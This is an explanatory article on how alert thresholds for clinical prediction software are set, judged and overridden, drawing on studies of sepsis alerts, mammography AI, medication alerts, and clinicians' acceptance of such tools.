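Net benefit combines both kinds of error in one number. For n patients and a threshold probability t, it is

true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last term expresses the harm of false alarms in units of true alerts. At a threshold of 10% it equals one-ninth, so nine false alarms cancel out one true alert. Multiplying the result by the 2,000 patients in the example gives the number of true alerts minus one-ninth of the number of false alarms.

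| Policy | One miss = 9 false alarms (t = 10%) | One miss = 14.25 (t = 6.6%) | One miss = 19 (t = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Higher threshold | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| Alert on everyone | −111 | −33 | 0 |
| Alert on nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two settings tie at 6.6%, as the rule predicts. The table includes the bottom two rows because an accurate model can still do no better than a policy that needs no model. In a full analysis, called a decision curve, researchers also recalculate who gets an alert at each value of t and plot the results across the range of thresholds clinicians consider reasonable.

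The range of reasonable thresholds can be wide. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and helps clinicians choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. A common recommendation is to operate extensively when the estimated risk is 10% or above, but clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. A surgeon using a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour, compared with up to 1.5 at 40%. Across the whole range, using ADNEX was better than operating extensively on everyone or on nobody, so the disagreement was no reason to reject the model, but it would change the surgery that many women were offered.

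### When a score of 10% does not mean 10%

The cost rule compares a probability with a cut-off, so it works only if the software's scores are calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among patients it gives a 10% risk, about 10% turn out to have the condition. Many models rank patients well without being calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would change neither its ranking of patients nor the usual measure of how well a model separates sick patients from the rest. But even women at extremely high risk would then fall below the cut-off for recommending extensive surgery.

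Real errors are smaller but still matter. In a test on 894 women, 434 had malignant tumours, 23% more than ADNEX had predicted. If a missed malignancy is nine times as bad as an unnecessary extensive operation, the rule gives a threshold of 10%. But a threshold of 6% produced the lowest expected harm, probably because the scores were too low for these women.

Some products give a score that only ranks cases and is not meant to be a probability, and *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that such scores cannot be used with the cost-based threshold. A hospital can instead try different cut-offs on its own past patients, count the misses and false alarms at each, and choose the one with the lowest total cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes this method, which needs reliable records of who had the disease but no calibrated probabilities. The comparison of 285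 false alarms with 20 misses was a small version of this method.

Good calibration does not guarantee that a model helps patients. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can make outcomes worse and still remain accurate after deployment, because its predictions can be self-fulfilling. For example, if a model predicts that a patient is unlikely to survive, doctors may withhold treatment as a result, and if the patient then dies, the prediction will be counted as correct.

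### The same threshold in a different place

Suppose the hospital installs its sepsis software on a second group of wards, where only 20 of 2,000 patients have sepsis. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the lower threshold produces 412 alerts, of which 16 are correct. Moving to the higher threshold avoids 297 false alarms but misses four more patients. That is about 74 false alarms avoided for each additional missed patient, compared with 14 on the first wards. A hospital that considers one missed patient as bad as 30 false alarms should choose the lower threshold on the first wards and the higher one on the second.

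The cost rule does not depend on how common sepsis is, so at 30 to one the cut-off is 3.2% on every ward. Performance differs between the two settings because the same score corresponds to a lower real risk on the second wards. Recalibrating the model for those wards would lower the scores there, and a 3.2% cut-off would then be right in both places.

A change in equipment can have the same effect as moving a threshold, as happened in breast screening in north-east Scotland. Researchers there tested Mia, a commercial program that scores mammograms for signs of cancer, on 55,916 past screening visits from 2016 to 2019. At the vendor's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia still ranked the women well, giving a woman with cancer a higher score than a woman without it about 95% of the time.

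The vendor used some of the local images to calculate a new threshold, which exposed a second problem. On four of the five mammography machines, the share of women Mia would recall jumped partway through the period. The jumps came at different times, each coinciding with an upgrade to that machine's software. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it, although nobody had changed Mia. The first human reader's recall rate showed no similar jump.

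The researchers ended up with one threshold for images taken before the upgrade (0.27) and another for those taken after it (0.43). On the images that the vendor had not used for this adjustment, the recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%, and the number of cancers Mia caught fell from 298 to 277, out of 303. That is roughly 760 false recalls avoided for each cancer lost. No screening service could recall half the women it sees, so this was an easy decision, but it was still a trade between false alarms and missed cancers. (Human readers had found all 303, so a service using Mia alongside a person might not have lost the 21.)

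Those results are for an old version of one product, but *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with Google's mammography system. On older images, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. The team then ran the system at 12 London sites during the winter of 2023–24, without letting it affect anyone's care. It recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

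After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and recall rates fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second. The team had aimed to stay within two percentage points of the human reader, but the second service's rate was still more than five points higher. The team used recall rates as a stand-in for accuracy because some cancers take years to be discovered. Tracking recall rates is a sensible way to notice a change, but it cannot show whether the software is recalling the right women. The share of women with cancer was also higher in the later weeks, so a lower recall rate was not necessarily better for patients.

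Similar surprises could well occur at other sites. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK's breast screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and radiation doses. It did not measure how much these differences alter AI scores.

A threshold can also work differently for two groups of patients on the same ward. Suppose the software gives one group scores that are half their true risk. A 6.6% threshold then triggers an alert for those patients only when their real risk reaches 13%, which treats one missed case in that group as equal to fewer than seven false alarms instead of 14. This difference is unintended, and overall accuracy figures might not reveal it. Kelly and colleagues found no concerning differences between groups at the thresholds they used, though at higher thresholds the system flagged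 Asian women and women in their fifties somewhat too often. Even two months of data from both services were not enough to rule such differences in or out for smaller groups.

### Whose values does the threshold contain?

Some philosophers of science and medicine object to built-in thresholds, even when the scores are accurate, because setting a threshold requires a value judgement. Many diagnostic models produce a probability, which the product converts into advice such as "recall this woman". Whoever sets the threshold for that advice must weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy. Patients weigh these differently: some would accept several biopsies to avoid a late diagnosis, while others dread surgery on a harmless lump. A developer who fixes one threshold for everybody makes this judgement for each patient, usually without telling her.

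One proposal is to either show the clinician the probability or adjust the threshold to the patient's own values, perhaps with a questionnaire like those financial advisers use to gauge attitudes to risk.

A patient's values can change the treatment threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for them by multiplying the threshold by the weight she gives to the harms of treatment relative to the harms of the disease. Suppose a disease kills 20% of untreated patients, and a treatment halves that risk but fatally harms 1% of those who take it. With equal weights, the threshold is 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.2), or 10%. For a patient who considers a death from treatment twice as bad as a death from disease, it is 20%. If she had a 15% chance of disease, she could reasonably decline treatment, while a patient with the same chance and equal weights could reasonably accept it.

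The proposal is harder to carry out than to justify, because the wording of a questionnaire can sway the answers, many patients have not heard of overdiagnosis, and some have no settled preference, so the software would still need a default. Showing the probability doesn't suit every user either. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed 15 nurses and doctors in Brisbane who used a score for deteriorating patients. The doctors found the score arbitrary and the probability of a specific event more meaningful. The nurses were less keen on probabilities and cared more about recommendations for responding to each score.

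Consistency and evidence also favor a single threshold. Two patients with the same results should not get different warnings because different nurses are on duty. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, so a hospital that has tested its software at one setting knows much less about how it performs at thirty different settings. The London sites needed weeks of monitoring to adjust a single threshold for each service, and still missed the target at one of them.

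The third consideration is equal treatment. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) treats a single threshold as a natural starting point, assuming that errors are equally harmful to everyone. It also notes that error rates will generally still differ between groups. Trying to equalise them can create a different unfairness. In discussing the detention of criminal defendants, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) shows that equal false positive rates require different thresholds for groups with different underlying rates. In a hospital, that would mean alerting for one patient but not for another at the same risk because they belong to different groups.

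This argument is good against thresholds that vary by group or by shift, but much weaker against thresholds that vary with what patients want. If the same error would harm two people differently, using the same threshold for both is not obviously equal treatment. The argument also assumes that the scores are calibrated for everyone. When staff cannot respond to every alert that the cost rule would justify, the threshold has to rise for somebody. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) suggests that a hospital might then raise it less for the most underserved group, even if this reduces the total benefit.

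Setting thresholds to minimise costs also requires deciding whose costs to count. In *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs*, Rogers (2023) simulated separate sepsis thresholds for 16 categories of diagnosis, chosen to minimise payments by Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. The estimated saving was up to $4.6 billion a year. But in some infectious-disease groups, patients with sepsis cost Medicare less than similar patients without it, possibly, Rogers notes, because they died sooner. If so, thresholds based on those payments could give the least weight to detecting sepsis in the groups where patients die from it soonest.

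How much a uniform threshold limits patients' say in their care depends on what follows the tool's result. A sepsis alert sends a nurse to the bedside within minutes, often to someone too ill to fill in a questionnaire, and much of the burden of a false alarm falls on the nurse and other waiting patients. The patient or her family can still discuss treatment afterwards. In breast screening, the case for using the woman's own threshold is much stronger, because there is time to ask her beforehand and she bears most of the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. It is especially strong if her score falls just below the built-in threshold, since she would otherwise get an all-clear without learning that she would have been called back under a slightly more cautious setting.

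## Who adjusts thresholds, and do they set them well?

The vendor or the hospital sets the built-in threshold, so clinicians often can't change it for a patient whose score falls just below it.

### Where the setting sits

A few products let users choose the alert threshold. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, cite a mammography aid from Hologic that offered nine combinations of sensitivity and false-prompt rate for two kinds of suspicious finding, masses and tiny calcium deposits. They add that some adjustable tools come with no guidance on choosing a setting, and that an adjustable threshold lets an organisation pass responsibility for some failures to its users.

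When the vendor fixes the threshold, a hospital that wants a different one has to ask the vendor to change it. In the United States, the manufacturer of a regulated device may need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A plan could cover a new alert threshold, for example by specifying the data for recalculating it and the lowest acceptable sensitivity. The manufacturer could then correct a bad threshold more easily, but the hospital still couldn't change it.

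Clinicians want to customise things other than thresholds. Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025), in *Be Really Careful about That*, interviewed 15 doctors and nurses about prototype displays of deterioration scores. One doctor wanted to see about three days of data in intensive care but only about eight hours in an emergency department. Hospitals can grant a request like that fairly safely, because it doesn't change which patients trigger an alert.

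### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model scored patients from 0 to 100, and Epic suggested alerting at a score between 5 and 8. The hospital operations committee at the University of Michigan chose 6, within that range (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Two county emergency departments also used 6, which *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes as Epic's recommendation.

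Kamran and colleagues tested Michigan's setting on 77,582 hospital stays and found that its apparent performance depended on which scores they counted. The last column below gives the probability that a patient with sepsis scored higher than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Scores counted | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 79% | 16% | 0.87 |
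| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 38% | 8% | 0.62 |
| Only those before both the criteria and any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 20% | 5% | 0.47 |

A threshold of 6 caught only one case in five when counting just the alerts that could have given clinicians new information. A committee that saw only the first row would think it caught four in five, because that row includes many alerts that came after staff had already ordered tests or treatment. A different threshold would hardly have helped. With a ranking accuracy of 0.47, moving the threshold changes how many alerts fire but does little to direct them to the right patients.

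The third row may be somewhat too harsh, because Kamran and colleagues treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that staff suspected sepsis, and doctors sometimes order these for other reasons.

In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan suspended the alerts because there were too many of them. The committee could have raised the threshold instead, but it would have had little evidence for choosing a new one while the mix of patients was changing so quickly. In an emergency, being able to switch off a tool may therefore be more useful than being able to adjust it. Kamran and colleagues' data include scores up to December 2020, so the hospital could still study the model after it stopped the alerts.

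### The same score at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for initial testing, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), but each health system makes the final choice.

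Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and calculated the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each:

| Health system | Score needed | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
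| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

The researchers calculated these scores for comparison, and the hospitals did not choose them as thresholds. Because the scores differ, copying a threshold from elsewhere is risky. At a threshold of 25, Michigan would miss more than 40% of its cases, while the other three would miss fewer than 40% but have more false alarms than the table implies. All four had already fine-tuned the model on their own past patients, so fine-tuning doesn't remove the need to choose a threshold locally. It may also explain part of the spread, since the four were no longer running exactly the same model.

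Some patients could not have been caught at any threshold. On Epic's advice, the researchers disregarded scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria during that period, so the analysis excluded them. The setting that caught 60% of the remaining cases would therefore have caught only about 42% of all cases.

The second version still ranked patients better than the first at every site. Its ranking accuracy stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis. A hospital choosing a threshold for this version faces a real trade-off, whereas Michigan's committee had little to gain from any setting of the first.

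### What a hospital has to check

Tuttle and colleagues tested the threshold of 25 at three hospitals in the Boston area, using the version without local fine-tuning and not showing its scores to clinicians. When they counted each hospital stay once, the threshold caught 62% of sepsis cases, with about six false alerts for every true one. The ratio rose to 24 to one when they instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. A committee might accept the threshold based on the first ratio but reject it based on the second.

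The threshold also performed differently by age. It caught 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34 and 67% among those over 69, but it raised false alarms for fewer than 1% of the younger patients without sepsis and nearly a third of the older ones. The 35% figure is uncertain because only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis, but the gap in false alarms is too large to dismiss. A hospital that looked only at the overall figures would not see how often the threshold raised false alarms for older patients.

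Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts for a set time. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. In Tuttle and colleagues' hour-by-hour analysis, a similar silence cut ranking accuracy from 0.62 to 0.53. They attribute the drop to early false alerts, which can suppress later ones that come just before sepsis begins. A hospital that lowers its threshold to get earlier warnings could therefore lose some of the most useful ones unless it tests the threshold and the silence period together.

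Even so, Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a more careful approach. An earlier alert at the study's emergency department had produced so many false positives that clinicians lost interest. For its replacement, the team set targets of 80% sensitivity and a false positive rate of about 7.2%, then chose a cut-off intended to avoid alert fatigue. Sensitivity was 76%, slightly below the target, while the false positive rate was lower than planned. Because the team had set its targets in advance, it could see how much sensitivity it had given up for fewer false positives.

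Sometimes it is also better to fix the cause of excess alerts than to change the threshold. In the intensive care unit at Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan, sepsis alerts fired more than twice as often as was desirable. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that routine respiratory treatments triggered about 15% of them. Others repeated because a nurse had not completed the follow-up form in the way the software required. Raising the threshold might have prevented some of these alerts, but unlike fixing the form, it could also have suppressed alerts for sick children.

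### Bedside monitors as an analogy

These studies measure the effects of a threshold once someone has set it, but not how often clinicians change an AI tool's threshold or ask someone else to change it. The closest evidence comes from bedside monitors, whose alarm limits nurses have long been able to change for individual patients.

Monitor alarms are only an analogy for sepsis alerts. Nurses know what a heart rate of 130 means, but an Epic sepsis score of 25 is hard to interpret without local data. Changing a sepsis threshold also usually affects everyone on the ward or in the hospital, whereas changing a monitor limit affects one patient.

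There is a strong case for adjusting monitor limits to the patient, since a heart rate that is normal for a baby would be alarming in a teenager, but nurses often leave the limits alone. Over one month in five adult intensive care units at a university hospital, staff changed the heart-rate limits for only about half of the patients who had heart-rate alarms. The changes usually came many hours later and were only a few beats a minute, too small to noticeably reduce the number of alarms. The other patients kept the limits set by whoever chose the defaults. Those limits may have suited some of them, or the nurses may have been too busy to change them.

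A hospital that changes its alarm defaults also needs to check for missed or delayed treatment, because fewer alarms would not prove that patients were safer.

### How well people choose

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people can set a threshold well. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, asked 72 engineering students to inspect products in a simulated factory. A red signal marked a product as probably faulty and a green one as probably sound. The students had no other information about each product, but they set the threshold for the red signal and could change it after every ten products. In some batches they lost 120 points for a missed fault and 50 for a false alarm, while in others these penalties were reversed. The share of faulty products was either 15% or 85%.

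The students tended to move the threshold in the right direction but not far enough. When the costs were reversed, the best setting moved by 1.7 units on the experiment's scale, while the students' average setting moved by less than 0.5. They fell short even though they knew the costs and the fault rate and learned after every decision whether they had been right, information that clinicians rarely have.

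Students who could see what share of red and green signals would be correct at each setting they considered lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 11.8 for those who could not. The students who saw the figures responded well to changes in the fault rate but paid too little attention to costs. Botzer and colleagues think they were following a rule of thumb, trying to keep one kind of signal right about 95% of the time and the other at least 80%.

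That rule would work badly for sepsis. Botzer and colleagues point out that when faults are rare, it leads to extremely high thresholds that detect very few of them. At the four health systems using Epic's second model, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, even at a setting that missed 40% of cases. A nurse who wanted four in five alerts to be correct would probably have to accept missing most patients with sepsis. Showing staff the positive predictive value is useful, but they also need to see the number of missed patients beside it.

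Botzer and colleagues describe a more encouraging result from a 1998 experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen. Participants performed nearly as well as people whose threshold was automatically set to the best value, even though they moved their own threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. So a poor setting doesn't always do much damage. Botzer and colleagues still recommend calculating thresholds from the costs and probabilities where possible, rather than leaving them to users.

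*The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (Meyer and Sheridan, 2017) analyses why users find it hard to set thresholds well. They have to collect the necessary information and then work out the right setting from it, which is especially hard because people react strongly to false alarms. Both obstacles are serious on a ward. In the earlier example of 2,000 patients, a nurse who cared for 200 of them would get about 28 fewer false alarms at the higher threshold. But the nurse might never hear about the two extra missed patients, who could be on another ward by the time they were diagnosed. Someone learning from that experience would tend to set the threshold too high.

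A committee with records from the whole hospital is better placed to choose the threshold, provided it looks for sepsis among patients who never triggered an alert. But a single setting may not suit every user. Gadala and colleagues had 47 people correct text with a simulated spell-checker and found that the better threshold depended on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the passage. For stronger spellers working on easier passages, the more sensitive setting reduced errors by 30%.

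This suggests that personal thresholds could help, but not that people should choose their own, because participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that had worked better for them. To get the benefit, an employer would have to measure how each person performs at different settings and then assign one. Gadala and colleagues think it is feasible to measure individual radiologists' misses and false alarms. It would be much harder for a sepsis alert that passes between several nurses and doctors. Gadala and colleagues also stress that each application needs its own tests, since they started with spell-checking because it was cheap to study.

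### More acceptance, but not necessarily more safety

Another reason to give people some control is that they may otherwise refuse to use the software. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high school students' results on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

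In a second experiment, 47% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2 percentiles and 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10. The size of the allowed adjustment therefore made little difference to how many chose the model. Participants who could make adjustments also produced more accurate forecasts overall, mainly because more of them used the model, which was better at the task than they were.

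The third experiment separated the two effects by assigning people to a method for the first round. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts freely were more satisfied but less accurate than those who had to accept them unchanged. People allowed only small adjustments were about as satisfied as those who could adjust freely. In the second round, when participants chose their own method, those making small adjustments were wrong by an average of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 20.3 for those adjusting freely and 24.5 for those relying on their own judgement.

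The participants in these experiments were lay people changing individual forecasts, not clinicians changing an alert threshold. If the same pattern holds in hospitals, letting staff adjust a threshold within a narrow, tested range might gain much of the acceptance with little loss of accuracy. Greater acceptance helped in the experiments because the model was better than the people using it, so whether it made patients safer would depend on the software. Epic's first sepsis model ranked Michigan's patients no better than chance before staff suspected sepsis, and greater acceptance of it could have led to more wasted work and false reassurance.

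Being able to adjust the model also seems to have made people more willing to use it unadjusted later. Among participants who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use its forecasts unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust it. Part of the gap may be because participants who couldn't adjust the model had made no forecasts themselves, and so had not seen how inaccurate their own forecasts would be. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that an adjustable setting will keep clinicians sceptical of the software.

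## How often do clinicians override or ignore the software?

Clinicians override most medication alerts. They can do so in seconds, whereas changing a threshold usually takes a committee or a vendor. Far fewer figures are available for learned models. Clinicians acknowledged 13% of sepsis alerts at one health system and evaluated 89% at another group of hospitals, though some of that gap may come from how each team counted.

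### Medication alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of the warnings that appear when a doctor orders a drug on a computer. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%.

In one of those studies, outpatient doctors placed about two million medication orders, and 7.9% of the orders triggered an alert. The doctors overrode 82,889 of the 157,483 alerts, or 52.6%. Overrides therefore affected only about 4% of all orders, but the rate varied greatly by type of alert:

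| Type of alert | Share overridden |
|---|---|
| Switch to a drug on the approved list | 85% |
| Patient's age | 79% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78% |
| Patient's allergy | 77% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% |
| Duplicate of an existing drug | 29% |

Duplicate alerts were the most common type, about a third of the total, and clinicians overrode them less often than other alerts. If the practices had switched them off and nobody had changed their behaviour, the overall override rate would have risen from 53% to about 65%. A hospital's override rate can therefore rise when it removes its better-received alerts, even if its doctors have not become more dismissive.

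Override rates also vary by setting. In another study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode 94% of drug-interaction alerts in an emergency department but only 57% on general wards. Emergency doctors often give a drug just once, which can make an interaction less worrying, but they may also have less time to read the warning.

Published override rates can differ even for a single hospital. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts. The review gives 46.2%, the lowest figure in its range, for what appears to be the same study. The two figures probably cover different alerts, since the review's entry lists six types and the 73.3% covers three. Reviewers judged about 60% of the hospital's overrides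 appropriate.

Some more recent override rates are even higher. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. The alerts concerned 9,111 patients, an average of 11 each, and more than half of the alerts were about opioids. Clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones. It is hard to infer much about clinicians' judgement from rates this high and uniform, because they would be much the same whether nearly every alert was useless or clinicians had stopped reading them.

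### Few figures for learned models

Most research on learned models does not measure whether clinicians treat them differently. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies from 17 specialties. About three-quarters of the studies tested the software on old patient records, with no clinician to accept or refuse its advice.

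According to the review, four studies reported override rates of 12% to 38%, and six reported that clinicians used the software in 45% to 89% of eligible cases. Those override rates are well below the ones for medication alerts. But the review later contradicts this account, stating that only one study reported override rates and none reported adoption, so the 12% to 38% range is weak evidence that clinicians override learned models less often than they override medication alerts.

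Even if the range is correct, a tool with a low override rate may still go unused in many eligible cases. If clinicians open a tool in 45 of 100 eligible cases and override 12% of its recommendations, they follow its advice in about 40 of the 100 cases. The clinicians who open it may also be the ones who already trust it, in which case the override rate leaves out most of the sceptics.

Broader estimates, which include fixed-rule software, suggest that low use is common. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, cite an analysis of 60 study groups in which clinicians' uptake averaged 34.2%. Henry and colleagues, who studied the TREWS sepsis system, write that with most systems, either users respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts or the hospital has to assign dedicated staff to respond.

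### What counts as accepting an alert

Some of the most detailed figures are for MedGuard, a machine-learning model from the Taiwanese company AESOP Technology. It checks whether each drug on a prescription fits one of the patient's recorded diagnoses, using associations its developers drew from 1.3 billion Taiwanese prescriptions. If no recorded diagnosis fits, it alerts the doctor and suggests diagnoses that would explain the drug. The doctor can add a suggested diagnosis to the record, enter a different one or decline.

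*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) followed 44 doctors who used MedGuard in a Taiwanese hospital's outpatient clinics during 2023. Some of the researchers work for AESOP. MedGuard flagged 10,006 of the doctors' 438,558 prescriptions (2.28%), and the doctors accepted at least one suggestion on 5,658 of the flagged prescriptions (56.55%).

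Doctors accepted 5,681 of MedGuard's 12,237 suggestions, or 46%. The researchers reported a higher acceptance rate because they counted prescriptions instead of suggestions. A flagged prescription with three suggestions counted as accepted even if the doctor declined two of them.

Accepting a MedGuard alert often means adding a missing diagnosis to the record rather than changing a drug. The diagnosis doctors most often added was ordinary high blood pressure. If a patient has been taking a blood-pressure drug for years and nobody has recorded why, adding the diagnosis makes the record more accurate without changing the treatment. In an earlier two-year study of MedGuard that Liu and colleagues describe, doctors accepted 48.88% of alerts, but only 28.08% of the accepted alerts, or about 14% of all alerts, led to a changed prescription. That study counted merely acknowledging an alert as acceptance,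 and it used a version of MedGuard that did not suggest diagnoses.

MedAware, another learned model, looks for prescribing errors such as unusual doses and drugs that do not fit the patient's diagnosis. On a hospital medical ward, its alert rate was 0.4%, and doctors changed the prescription in response to 43% of the alerts. MedGuard's 57% acceptance rate is not directly comparable because it used a looser definition of acceptance. The share of alerts that led to a changed prescription was about three times as high for MedAware as for the earlier version of MedGuard, although the wards, patients and types of error were all different.

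Acceptance of MedGuard's alerts also varied widely between specialties. Eye doctors accepted 97% and obstetricians and gynaecologists 90%, but psychiatrists accepted 25% and rheumatologists and surgeons none. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the refusals to drugs that doctors prescribe to prevent a problem rather than treat one. For example, rheumatologists often prescribe omeprazole to protect the stomach from steroids, and MedGuard suggested that these patients had acid reflux or an ulcer. Accepting the alert would have put a false diagnosis in the patient's record. The average acceptance rate of 57% therefore combines specialties where the software fitted the work well with others where refusing its alerts was often the only sensible response.

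### When a dismissal is a diagnosis

A doctor who overrides a drug-interaction alert usually accepts that the patient is taking both drugs and decides to go ahead anyway. A clinician who dismisses a TREWS alert, which flags possible sepsis, is instead recording a diagnostic judgment that the patient does not have sepsis.

Henry and colleagues report that TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits at five hospitals over two years and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians eventually evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. They therefore confirmed about 10,700 alerts, evaluated another 17,400 without confirming sepsis, and never evaluated about 3,500.

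Several different "override rates" could come from this one log. Clinicians did not confirm sepsis in 62% of the alerts they evaluated, which is 55% of all alerts. Adding the unanswered alerts brings the figure to 66%. Someone interested only in whether clinicians ignored the system would report 11%. (Some of the unconfirmed alerts may have been paused rather than dismissed, which would make the true dismissal rate lower.)

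A dismissal rate of 62% is not necessarily alarming, because clinicians can be right to dismiss an alert. A sepsis alert is meant to catch patients who might have sepsis, and many of them will turn out not to have it. In the earlier example of 2,000 patients, a clinician who never made a mistake would dismiss 83% of alerts at the lower threshold and 61% at the higher one, because those are the percentages that were false. At other hospitals, fewer than 20% of patients flagged by rules like those TREWS replaced had sepsis, so the same clinician would have dismissed more than 80% there.

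Doctors placed great value on examining the patient before deciding whether an alert was right because, as one emergency physician put it, the system "can't help you with what it can't see". But doctors could still be wrong, and since the 38% is the share that clinicians confirmed, a patient whose sepsis they wrongly dismissed would count as a false alarm. Some clinicians seemed aware of this risk. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms were obvious, they suggested evidence from a clinical trial or seeing a patient diagnosed with sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

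### Where the 13% figure comes from

The claim that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023 has weaker support than its publication in a journal suggests. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites Edelson, Churpek and colleagues' *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for the figure, but the main text of that paper does not mention the 13% or report how often staff acknowledged any alert. The paper compares six scores for general deterioration, using 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health system. One of the six is Epic's Deterioration Index, which is a separate product from its sepsis model.

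AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) reports that Epic's sepsis model raised more than 140,000 alerts across Yale New Haven Health in the first ten months of 2023, and that staff acknowledged 13% of them. That is about 460 alerts a day, roughly 400 of which nobody acknowledged. The recap summarises a talk by Jennifer Johnson, a critical care nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health.

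The recap contrasts the 13% with the response to eCART, a rival score that Yale adopted and that came first in the comparison of six. It reports that nurses completed a sepsis screen or recorded how worried they were for more than 90% of patients with raised eCART scores. AgileMD makes eCART, and the company's co-founder, Dana Edelson, led the comparison and spoke at the webinar.

The contrast may well reflect a real improvement, but the 13% is a share of alerts and the 90% is a share of patients. If a patient triggers five alerts and a nurse responds only to the first, the response rate is 20% by alert and 100% by patient. Yale also monitored how quickly staff acknowledged raised eCART scores and whether they completed the recommended steps, so nurses may have responded partly because managers were watching. Closer monitoring might have improved the response to Epic's alerts too.

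Johnson was in a good position to know the figure, and it is plausible given how often the alerts fired. But the recap does not define "acknowledged", and one talk, summarised by a competitor, is weak evidence for a general claim about how clinicians treat AI.

### Red, yellow and green in Nairobi

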